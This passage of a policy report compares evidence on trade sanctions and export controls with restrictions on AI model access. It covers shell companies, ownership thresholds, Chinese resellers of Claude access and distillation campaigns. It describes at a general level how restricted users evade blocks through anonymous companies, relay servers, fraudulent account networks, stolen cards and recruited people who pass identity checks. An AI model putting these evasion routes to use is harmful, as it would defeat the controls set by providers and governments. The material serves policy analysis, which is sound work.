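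Ordinary Iraqis suffered much of the harm from the embargo on Iraq. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, describes Iraq as the case critics of embargoes cite most, and associates broad sanctions with lower life expectancy, higher child mortality, less schooling and more corruption. An authoritarian government can also decide who suffers under an embargo. Saddam's government could penalise its opponents and reward its supporters, so the embargo may have strengthened its hold on the country.

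Researchers still disagree about how many Iraqis died under the embargo. A survey UNICEF published in 1999 implied that about half a million more children under five died between 1991 and 1998 than would have if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Surveys after Saddam's fall found no comparable rise in child mortality, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that his government had manipulated the earlier data. Critics blamed the Security Council, while American and British officials accused Saddam of misusing relief supplies. Even if the half-million figure is wrong, the embargo impoverished people who had no say in the invasion of Kuwait.

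Governments had shifted from embargoes to targeted sanctions long before anyone corrected the figure. By 2015 the UN had 16 committees managing sanctions, mostly against individuals and non-state groups, according to *Understanding United Nations targeted sanctions*. Complete trade bans affected about 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but Felbermayr and colleagues put the share since 2003 at less than 0.1%.

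### What the UN's targeted sanctions achieved

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners, produced the most systematic study of the newer, targeted approach. The study covers all the targeted sanctions the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014, in 23 country regimes, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, which hosted the project.

The researchers split the 23 regimes into 63 episodes because a regime can change over the years. A new episode usually begins when a Security Council resolution changes the type of sanction, the target, the purpose or the enforcement. They can then record, for example, that sanctions on a country failed for three years and worked once the Council added an asset freeze. They left out periods when the UN imposed comprehensive sanctions, as it did on Haiti and the former Yugoslavia, so the study has no embargoes on whole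 countries to compare with targeted sanctions.

The researchers also identified the purposes of each episode and scored it separately for each one. Sanctions *coerce* if they make the target change its behaviour, as when Libya handed over suspects in the 1990s. They *constrain* if they make a forbidden activity harder or more expensive, whether or not the target wants to stop. They *signal* if they mark the target as having broken an international norm and damage its standing. One episode can have all three purposes.

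Each score has two parts, a mark from 1 to 5 for the outcome and a mark from 0 to 5 for the contribution of UN sanctions to that outcome. An episode counts as effective only if the outcome earns at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, where a 3 means that sanctions reinforced other measures.

A hypothetical rebel group under an arms embargo might ignore every demand to stop fighting, but pay more for smuggled weapons and have to change its tactics slightly. The embargo might score 1 for coercion and 4 for constraint. If the researchers also think it reinforced the work of UN peacekeepers, they would record the episode as effective at constraining the group but not at coercing it.

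By this method, UN sanctions were effective at coercing about 10% of the time, and at constraining or signalling about 27% of the time. Biersteker, who helped lead the consortium, and van Bergeijk conclude that sanctions are nearly three times as effective at constraining or signalling as at coercing.

Part of that gap may come from how the two scales are defined. A sanction scores 4 for coercion only if the target meets most of the Security Council's demands. A 4 for constraint is easier to reach, because the target need only face higher costs, make minor changes of strategy and show some sign that it may be in difficulty. A sanction can therefore score 4 for constraint with little effect on the war.

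The contribution mark depends heavily on judgement because the UN rarely uses sanctions alone, and the researchers had to decide how much of an outcome to credit to sanctions rather than to negotiators, peacekeepers or troops. Ten percent of 63 episodes is only about six, so scoring three of those differently would have halved the rate. Episodes from the same regime also share a country and often a leader, so the 63 episodes aren't independent tests.

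In the consortium's data, one type of sanction on its own, such as an arms embargo or a travel ban, was never effective. Effective episodes combined between three and four types on average. The measures may strengthen one another, but other efforts may also explain part of this pattern. The Security Council probably adds sanctions in the crises it cares about most, and it is likely to send peacekeepers and mediators to the same places.

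### Why the success rates for country sanctions are hard to compare

The best-known figures for country sanctions come from a database that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott began. Early analyses of it found that sanctions achieved their stated aims in a quarter to a third of cases, according to *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024). The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this rate was far too high. He re-examined the 40 cases that the database then listed as successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

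The Global Sanctions Database is much larger, with 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023, and it classifies outcomes using official statements. Felbermayr and colleagues report that of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 5% in a negotiated settlement and 15% in failure. The remaining 40% or so are still in force. Of the cases that have ended, about two thirds succeeded at least partly.

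Official statements are a weak basis for such a high figure, because a government that wants to lift sanctions has a reason to announce that they worked. Djankov and Su used an earlier release of the same database but looked at measured conditions in the target countries instead, and concluded that human rights sanctions tend to fail. Their method may understate the effect of sanctions, because governments impose them on countries where rights are already deteriorating, and the deterioration might have been worse without them.

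Biersteker and van Bergeijk compare an average success rate of 22% for the UN's targeted sanctions with 33% for the Hufbauer database, and infer that targeted sanctions do not seem significantly less effective than comprehensive ones. The comparison is weak evidence because the 33% covers targeted and comprehensive sanctions together, so it is not a success rate for embargoes. The 22% also averages over all three purposes, while the Hufbauer figure measures whether sanctions achieved a stated policy goal, which is closer to coercion. Using only the UN figure for coercion widens the gap to 10% against 33%, but the two teams also defined success differently, and one counted whole cases while the other counted episodes.

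Selection bias also complicates the comparison. Governments tend to save their harshest measures for their most stubborn opponents, so embargoes could have a poor record even if they put more pressure on the target than targeted sanctions do. And when the threat of sanctions is enough, the success may never enter the data because no sanctions are imposed.

In all the databases, though, sanctions usually fail to change a government's mind. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find a success rate of almost 50% where trade with the sanctioning country was worth more than 10% of the target's economy. About 40% of successes came in the first year, while at least 60% of failures lasted more than three years. Over time, targets find new suppliers and rearrange their economies, and a government that has survived the worst year has less reason to give in.

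### What happens to a company on a list

Studies of individual companies avoid some of these problems because they measure revenue or employment rather than judge whether a policy succeeded. In *The sword and the shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2019) studied the sanctions that the United States and the European Union imposed on Russian firms and individuals from 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, by comparing sanctioned firms with similar firms that were not sanctioned. In a presentation of the work, Ahn put the losses at about a quarter of revenue, half of asset value and a third of employment.

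Sanctioned Russian firms lost more in industries that depended on Western services. But those that mattered to the state did better than the others. *The sword and the shield* attributes this to government protection. That protection cost the state money, so the sanctions still did some harm, though taxpayers or other businesses bore part of it.

Other studies of the same sanctions found much less harm to the targeted firms. Gaur, Settles and Väätänen compared 180 sanctioned Russian firms and their subsidiaries with more than 36,000 others between 2011 and 2020. They found lower revenue and employment in the short term, which they attributed to the time firms need to adjust, according to the University of Florida (2023). *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that found the named firms gained on average, because the Russian government compensated them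 with subsidies. The results evidently depend heavily on which firms are studied and which firms they are compared with.

The Chinese case is a closer parallel to AI, because the United States uses the Entity List to restrict technology there. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, January 2026) compares changes in the finances of 149 Chinese companies after listing with changes at unlisted companies in the same industries. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and staff by 33%. The fall in revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure comes from companies that Commerce listed before 2020.

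The listed companies shrank but showed no sign of approaching insolvency, partly because the researchers needed at least three years of accounts after listing and so left out any company that closed or stopped reporting. This could make the Entity List look less damaging than it is. The data could also overstate the damage, because the researchers can't see whether a company moved business to a new affiliate that isn't on the list. If it did, some of the missing revenue is in the affiliate's accounts.

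The US government lists these companies mainly to slow their technology, not to lower their revenue, and the evidence that listing does this is mixed. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing led to fewer and less influential patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms that already held many patents had smaller declines.

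*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, by contrast, reports that the research intensity of listed manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. A company can also spend more on research because it has to reinvent something it used to buy. Huawei built its own operating system after losing access to Google's services in 2019, which was an achievement but also an expense it would otherwise have avoided.

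Together, the Chinese studies are good evidence that being named hurts a company that relies on American suppliers or partners, but much weaker evidence that it stops the company from doing what got it listed.

### What happens when a ban covers a whole country

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments went beyond sanctioning named targets and banned the sale of thousands of products to anyone in Russia, regardless of what the buyer had done. The banned goods had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports, far short of a total embargo like the one on Iraq.

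Egorov and colleagues traced the effects using Russian customs records and the accounts of more than two million firms. Russia's imports of banned products from sanctioning countries fell by 62% relative to imports that remained legal. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by close to 150%, but most of these goods were made elsewhere and passed through those countries on the way to Russia. In total, Russia's imports of the banned products still fell by 27%.

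Firms that had bought the banned goods before the war lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. The losses were no smaller in 2023 than in 2022.

These bans seem to have done more overall than the lists of 2014, and they are fair evidence against the claim that rerouting makes trade sanctions pointless. But although the bans covered the whole country and reduced total supply, Egorov and colleagues report that they did not reduce Russia's imports of the critical components that go directly into weapons. The Russian military, the most important buyer to stop, wanted those parts more than other buyers wanted goods such as industrial pumps, and presumably it would pay whatever the middlemen charged.

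A company on the Entity List loses legal access to almost all controlled American goods, while many of the Russian firms had bought only one or two of the banned products. This helps explain why the loss was 14% under the country-wide ban and 58% under the Entity List. The smaller figure doesn't mean that country-wide bans are gentler, because they affect a very large number of companies and the Entity List affects only a few.

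### What carries over to AI access

When OpenAI bans a propagandist, it takes away a tool without making any demand the person could meet. The consortium would class this as constraint, so the 27% success rate is a closer guide than the 10% for coercion. The country rules of OpenAI and Anthropic also mainly constrain, since no Russian user can regain access by behaving better.

By contrast, the proposed sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are meant to coerce. Their supporters hope that the three companies will stop distilling American models to avoid losing chips and bank accounts. Coercion has the worse record, but a narrow demand on a commercial company may be easier to meet than the Security Council's demands on a government at war. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets comply more readily with narrow demands than with broad ones.

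Neither percentage is a forecast for AI restrictions, because the consortium studied governments and armed groups. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo (2023) argue in *Hard Targets* that, even in sanctions research, methods designed for states fit criminal groups badly, since criminals want money and sanctions against them often have no clear end point. The hackers and propagandists described in AI companies' reports have at least as much in common with criminal networks as with governments.

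The largest difference is how easily the target can replace what it loses. A sanctioned bank or chipmaker may need years to find another source of dollars or machine tools, while a banned AI user may need only a new email address and phone number, or an account with a different company. The man in Bangladesh who ran 29 Claude accounts had in effect arranged his replacements in advance. For a ban on an individual account, 27% therefore looks too high.

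An AI provider such as Anthropic can watch how customers use its models and cut a customer off in the middle of a task. No sanctions office has this advantage. Once an American machine tool reaches a factory abroad, the exporter has little idea what the buyer makes with it.

A provider can also keep its bans up to date far more easily than a government can, because it can close an account without a rule-making process. From 2018 to 2024, the US Commerce Department added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average, and these updates caught firms that had changed their names. But it added nobody between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). A listed firm could have set up a new company during those eight months without Commerce adding it to the list.

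Refusing someone a product or service hurts them more the more they need it. Ahn and Ludema saw this in industries that relied on Western services, and Cao and colleagues saw it in firms with American co-inventors. In AI, a propagandist who wants social media posts loses little by using the next best model, but a group trying to break into a hardened network could lose several months. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers would also lose something, because it wants to copy the strongest model it can.

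A delay of several months would be a modest result for a trade embargo, but it may matter more in AI. If denying access keeps an attacker from using a model for hacking for half a year, defenders can use the same model in the meantime to repair their software. The benefit depends on defenders doing so, and the delay helps much less against an opponent who needs to succeed only once, at any time.

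Advance warning can weaken a restriction. Djankov and Su cite research in which the threat of sanctions increased trade, because buyers stocked up. Most AI users can't do this because they don't know what they will want to ask next month, but a laboratory that distils can collect a large store of answers to train on. OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice of its block in 2024, and H.R. 8283 as introduced would give distillers months. Ordinary customers need notice to move their software elsewhere, so it makes sense to warn them but cut off suspected distillers at once.

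The consortium's finding about single measures suggests that a model ban would achieve little by itself. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, probably suffered more from losing its social media accounts than from losing ChatGPT. Against a company such as Zhipu, the United States can combine a model ban with limits on chips and cloud computing. But the Chinese government can respond with subsidies and computing power of its own, much as Russia protected its most important firms.

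The main humanitarian argument against embargoes applies only weakly to AI. A student in Tehran who can't use Claude has lost something useful, but she hasn't lost food or medicine, and she can download another model. Blanket restrictions on AI still shut out many harmless people, and companies afraid of penalties may refuse more customers than the rules require, as banks often do. These harms are real, but much less serious than those people feared in Iraq.

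The Russian product bans are therefore a better parallel than Iraq for a country-wide AI restriction. They suggest that such a restriction could reduce total use and raise costs for ordinary companies despite widespread evasion, but that the best-funded military and intelligence users would be the last to lose access. The Chinese and Russian operators whom OpenAI caught using VPNs fit that pattern. A 27% fall in supply would be a considerable success if the purpose is to slow a country's AI industry, but it might achieve nothing if the purpose is to keep a hacking tool from an intelligence service.

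## How do subsidiaries and shell companies get round a list of names?

A seller who screens customers against a list looks for matching names, so a company registered last week will match nothing, even if a listed company owns all of it. In many countries, forming a company takes hours or days and can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. To add the new company to the list, a government has to investigate and issue a new rule.

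The new company may be an ordinary subsidiary, whose parent anyone can look up. Or it may be a *shell company*, which has no real business and whose papers may not reveal who controls it. An *ownership rule* can cover a subsidiary automatically, but it affects a shell only if someone identifies its owner.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

Most shell companies are legal and serve ordinary purposes, such as holding assets. Customers usually buy them from firms called corporate service providers. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, expects countries to ensure that the authorities can trace a company's real owner. In practice, tracing the owner depends on whether the provider asked the customer for identification.

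Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether providers that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity. In 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted to form a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked what identity documents he would need. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, so they could attribute average differences in the replies to the wording. In the basic version, the consultant came from a small, rich country such as Denmark or New Zealand. In another, he lived in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government procurement. In a third, he worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and was a citizen of a country that the researchers thought providers would associate with terrorism.

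Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. If the many providers that never answered are counted as refusing, a customer had to write to about 12 providers in the international sample, or about 11 in the United States, to get one offer of an anonymous company. American providers answered far fewer emails, but 41.5% of those that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Providers in tax havens were stricter, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, put the number of approaches needed there at more than 25.

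The providers paid little attention to who was asking. In the international sample, 8.7% of the basic emails led to an offer with no identity check, compared with 8.9% of the emails from the procurement consultant and 5.4% of those from the charity consultant. Mentioning the rules, or the penalties for breaking them, did not make providers more likely to comply. When the customer offered extra money for secrecy, the share of emails that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 19% to 14%.

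These figures count offers, and a provider that promised secrecy by email might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. But the consultants were strangers with no introductions, and a large company with its own lawyers, or an intelligence service, would presumably have found it easier.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails asking for shell companies. Of these emails, 10% produced an offer with no identity check, up from 8.7%, and 5.6% met with full compliance, down from 9.7%. Findley and colleagues caution that the decline may not be real because the two rounds used different pools of providers, but there was no sign of improvement.

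Governments had tried to make ownership more transparent in the meantime. At the time of the first experiment, the researchers knew of only one company register, in Jersey, that recorded real owners. Britain and the European Union then promoted public registers of owners, but as of January 2022 these accepted people's declarations without proof. One owner on the British register gave his name as Jesus Christ and his country of residence as Heaven. Britain began to require identity checks on company directors and owners in November 2025. In March 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the ownership reports that Congress had required a few years earlier.

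A shell company can look like a normal customer to an AI provider because it has a legal name, an address and a registration number. It also needs a way to pay, so a bank may have a chance to ask who owns it. But a related experiment found that banks, too, were largely indifferent to risk when shell companies asked to open accounts.

### Why 36% can count and 49% may not

An ownership rule lets a government cover subsidiaries without naming each one. Under the US Treasury's *50% rule*, a company counts as blocked if blocked parties own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

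When the Treasury blocks a company, it also blocks any company in which the blocked one owns at least half, and it applies this rule one step at a time down a chain of ownership. Suppose a blocked parent owns 60% of company A, and A owns 60% of company B. A is blocked because the parent owns at least half of it, and B is blocked because A owns at least half of it, even though the parent's share of B is only 36% (60% of 60%). Miller Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces the Treasury's own example, in which each stake is exactly 50%. A chain of five such stakes would leave the parent with about 3% of the last company, and that company would still be blocked. This makes sense because a majority owner at each step can usually decide what the next company does, however little of the profit reaches the parent.

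The Treasury also adds up the stakes of different blocked owners. If two unrelated blocked owners each hold 25% of a company, the company is blocked. Crowell's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* dates this rule to August 2014, when the Treasury reversed its earlier guidance.

If a blocked party owns 49% of a company and no other blocked party owns a share, the rule doesn't cover that company. Stakes just below the threshold can also keep a company further down the chain outside the rule. Suppose the blocked parent owns 49% of C and 49% of D, and C and D each own half of E. Neither C nor D is blocked, so their stakes in E don't count. The rule therefore doesn't cover E, even though the parent's 49% interest in it is larger than its 36% interest in B, which the rule does cover.

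Some ownership rules apply at "50% or more" and others only at "more than 50%". The table assumes that the two kinds are otherwise the same.

| Who owns the company | Restricted parties' share | "50% or more" | "More than 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted parent, through two stakes of 60% | 36% | Covered | Covered |
| Two restricted owners with 25% each | 50% | Covered | Not covered |
| A restricted company and a German partner, equally | 50% | Covered | Not covered |
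| A restricted parent with a direct stake of 49% | 49% | Not covered | Not covered |
| A restricted parent, through 49% stakes in two equal owners | 49% | Not covered | Not covered |

The wording therefore decides what happens to an equal joint venture, which the Treasury's rule covers and Anthropic's ownership threshold does not.

Ownership and control often go together, but a shareholder with 30% may control a company if thousands of small investors hold the rest, or if it has the right to appoint most of the directors. An owner can also drop below 50% without losing real influence by selling a few shares to a friendly business partner. A test of control would cover such cases and be harder to avoid than a percentage threshold, but it would also be harder to apply, because the seller would have to judge private agreements and relationships that it may know nothing about.

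### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List had no ownership rule. The restrictions covered a listed company's branch in its own country, because a branch is legally part of the company, but did not cover a separate foreign subsidiary unless the Commerce Department listed it too.

On 30 September 2025, Commerce's "Affiliates Rule" extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, 2025). The bureau, which runs export controls within Commerce, complained that listed companies could create new foreign companies to deceive exporters. It had been spending a lot of effort on rules that named these new companies one by one, knowing that the listed companies could form more.

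The bureau added listed owners' stakes together, as the Treasury does. In one of its examples, listed company A owns 35% of a company and listed company B owns 15%, so the restrictions apply because the total is 50%. The bureau said exporters already knew the 50% test from sanctions work, but it invited comments on a lower threshold. A significant minority stake, or a board that shared members with a listed company, did not trigger the restrictions but counted as a "red flag" that required the exporter to investigate further.

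Under the rule, an exporter who shipped to a covered company could also be liable even without knowing who owned it. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer, but couldn't establish how much, had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping. This gives sellers a strong reason to look into ownership, but it is less effective when an owner is well hidden, because nothing would prompt the seller to look.

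The rule was in force for about six weeks before Commerce suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 and scheduled it to return automatically a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which Commerce filed on 5 November 2026, prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the US-China trade truce.

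The Entity List is once again mostly a list of names, and a listed company's foreign subsidiary can buy American goods unless Commerce has listed the subsidiary too. The suspension may have helped the United States in trade talks. It has also given listed companies more than a year's notice of which holdings they would need to reduce.

### Lawful sales in Singapore

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent openly own the Singapore subsidiaries that buy from OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon's 1260H list names all three parents but doesn't forbid private sales to them or their subsidiaries, although press coverage in July 2026 presented the sales as a way round it. The two providers' own country lists stop customers in Hangzhou or Shenzhen from signing up, but a subsidiary satisfies those lists by being in Singapore.

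OpenAI defended the result to the Financial Times, saying "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," The Next Web reports. It relies on monitoring instead, and when it suspended Alibaba-linked users in June, it also reported their activity to the US government. Google conceded that geographic restrictions do little to stop a determined user.

Monitoring can reveal what a customer in Singapore asks, but not where the answers go. An employee there can send useful code to headquarters in China within seconds. OpenAI's approach may work fairly well against hackers and distillers, because their requests tend to follow patterns, but it can't stop Alibaba from getting ordinary engineering help.

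The Affiliates Rule would not have stopped these sales even if it had been in force. Commerce applied it to the Entity List, to a separate list of military users and to certain Treasury sanctions, but not to the 1260H list. Commerce has also given conflicting signals about whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the most advanced models kept from Chinese companies wherever they log in. That would be a country rule based on ownership, so it would cover Alibaba without naming it.

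Congress could instead ban sales to companies on the 1260H list, with an ownership rule to cover their subsidiaries. Whether each company belonged on the list would then matter much more. Alibaba has already asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious".

### Megaspeed and Apex

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to add a name to the Entity List. The case concerns chips, but the US Commerce Department used the same list that many people want to use against AI developers.

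Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions was set up in Singapore in July 2023. In January 2024 it signed an agreement with Megaspeed, under which Megaspeed would rent AI computing power to Alibaba, according to a person close to Alibaba. Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June 2024, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. These details come from corporate and customs records that Bloomberg examined, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. The person close to Alibaba called the payment a standard deposit for cloud companies that want a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

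The Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. According to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean officials also visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

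On 23 November 2026, Commerce filed the rule that put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List. This was 17 months after the site visit and at least 22 months, possibly almost three years, after the investigation opened. Part of the wait fell in the eight months when Commerce added nobody to the list. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the case. They haven't shown that the contacts did.

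Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the government required it to, but Megaspeed already had the chips from its earlier orders.

Commerce listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and two of the entries also carry the alias "7Road International", according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The Affiliates Rule would have only slightly reduced the need to name each company, because an ownership rule extends restrictions from owners to the companies they own, not the reverse. If Commerce had listed Megaspeed alone, the rule would have covered subsidiaries in which Megaspeed held at least half, but not Swiftdata, the Singapore company that now owns Megaspeed, or Apex, a Megaspeed customer that belonged to Alibaba.

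Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted chips subject to US export restrictions, and promised to pursue every legal avenue. Alibaba could be right about the past and still lose, since Commerce needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk. Commerce hasn't said publicly what it found out about Apex. If Apex only rented time on chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, it may have done nothing that the 2024 rules prohibited. Alibaba's subsidiary helped finance Megaspeed's expansion with an advance payment of $474 million, which is some reason to think the two companies were close but doesn't show that any chip was diverted.

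Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Both countries' investigations were still open as of late November, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). The Entity List does not prevent anyone from moving the business to an eighth company, which Commerce would then have to find and name.

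A week before the listing, Commerce filed a rule on advanced chips that doesn't rely on names. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule covers such a parent's new subsidiary from its first day, wherever the subsidiary is registered. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some buyers with American headquarters. Commerce has in effect used country rules to make up for the weakness of its list, so many businesses that had nothing to do with Megaspeed will need licences. The rule still depends on someone knowing who the ultimate parent is.

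### Lessons from the spyware trade

The Atlantic Council argues that governments are repeating in AI policy a mistake they made with spyware, software that secretly monitors people's phones and computers. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely, so spyware companies moved to where the rules were weakest. The think tank's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the market from 1992 to 2024, found companies setting up foreign subsidiaries to avoid restrictions. When Israel's export controls limited QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company, it used a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers.

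The Atlantic Council therefore concludes that governments should regulate the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors instead of pursuing one company at a time. It wants resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners. It also wants governments to track the officers and controlling owners of restricted companies when they appear elsewhere, extend screening of American investment abroad to offensive AI, and bring allies into the effort.

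The comparison with spyware is imperfect because spyware's sellers moved, while in AI mostly the buyers set up subsidiaries. The best AI models come from a few large American companies that can't easily relocate and that a government can instruct, so sellers are probably easier to control than the spyware record suggests. Buyers are probably harder to control, because they have even less to move than a spyware company does. A new customer may need little more than a registration and a way to pay.

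Tracking people is the most promising of the proposals. A new company costs a few hundred dollars to set up, but an experienced founder or chief engineer is hard to replace and keeps the same reputation at a new company. The Atlantic Council would track only officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries, which would spare thousands of ordinary former employees of restricted companies. A careful evader could still name a stand-in on the papers, and corporate service providers also supply nominee directors and shareholders for a fee.

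Disclosure of ownership would work well for subsidiaries like those in Singapore, which don't hide who owns them. For shell companies, it would need documents and someone to check them, because shells could otherwise name false owners. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council also suggested expanding the Affiliates Rule, which Commerce had already suspended. Screening investment seems less relevant to model access, because a company doesn't need American investors to buy an API subscription.

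The case for involving allies is stronger. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the Megaspeed listing that he did not want companies to use his country to get around American export controls. His government can order a company service provider in Singapore to open its files and show who the client was, which neither Commerce nor an AI provider can do.

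## How much access do blocked users still get through resellers and false accounts?

Most people in China who want to use Claude can buy access from a reseller through a Chinese payment app, often for far less than an American customer pays. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that this trade had expanded rapidly. By then Anthropic's ownership rule was more than a year old, and the company had been checking some users' identities for six months.

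A reseller takes a customer's request, sends it to Claude from one of its own accounts, and passes back the answer. Chinese developers call such a service a "transfer station". These services break Anthropic's terms and are also technically illegal in China, because AI services must register with the government. According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), the Chinese authorities mostly leave the smaller ones alone.

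### Who buys, and at what price

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says the buyers include companies, professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, says they want cheap usage and a way around country blocks, and some also want data for distillation.

The clearest evidence of how common unofficial access is comes from AI researchers' published code. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code behind papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 had used at least one unofficial service. The team then searched other code for the same services and found 17 of them in 187 papers, mostly by authors in places where access is restricted, such as China. These figures cover only researchers who published their code, so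 they may understate how common unofficial access is.

Other measurements count servers, sales or resellers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, identified 10,867 resale servers in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000. The top seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions, according to CNAS. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were reselling access, an occupant told The Information for *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. These figures don't show how many customers there are, since one server may serve a single person or thousands.

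According to Qian, resellers usually charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, compared 49 resellers and found that the ten cheapest charged 94% to 98% less. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. Resellers can charge so little partly because they abuse promotions and flat-rate subscriptions, and some pay with stolen credit cards.

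The country block is therefore only one reason for the trade. It gives resellers a large group of customers who can't buy lawfully. But even if a student in Shanghai could buy from Anthropic, they would still save most of the price by using a reseller. If Anthropic opened its service to China, many of these customers would probably keep buying from resellers.

### Why banning one seller changes little

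Few resellers do everything themselves. Qian describes a chain in which some businesses acquire accounts in bulk, others run the servers, and others sell to the public. If Anthropic closes one reseller's accounts, the supplier can sell new ones to a competitor, and customers can move to that competitor. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms, so no single ban did it much damage.

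Pressuring the companies that host the servers would run into a similar problem. Team Cymru found the first 10,867 servers on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Many of these networks also carry traffic from ordinary businesses, so an AI provider that blocked whole networks would cut off legitimate customers.

Bans cost sellers money. CNAS found one large reseller that lists "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. But a business that can charge a tenth of the official price can evidently absorb that cost. Sellers also disappear often, though the market continues. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper.

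As identity checks have become stricter, resellers have started selling ways to pass them. Qian reports, based partly on informal conversations, that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Criminals can later use those people's faces to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

### The distillation campaigns

Some of the customers are AI laboratories. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 differed greatly in how much they took. An "exchange" in the table is one request and its answer.

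| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | Evidence linking them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of other answers, and politically safe replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
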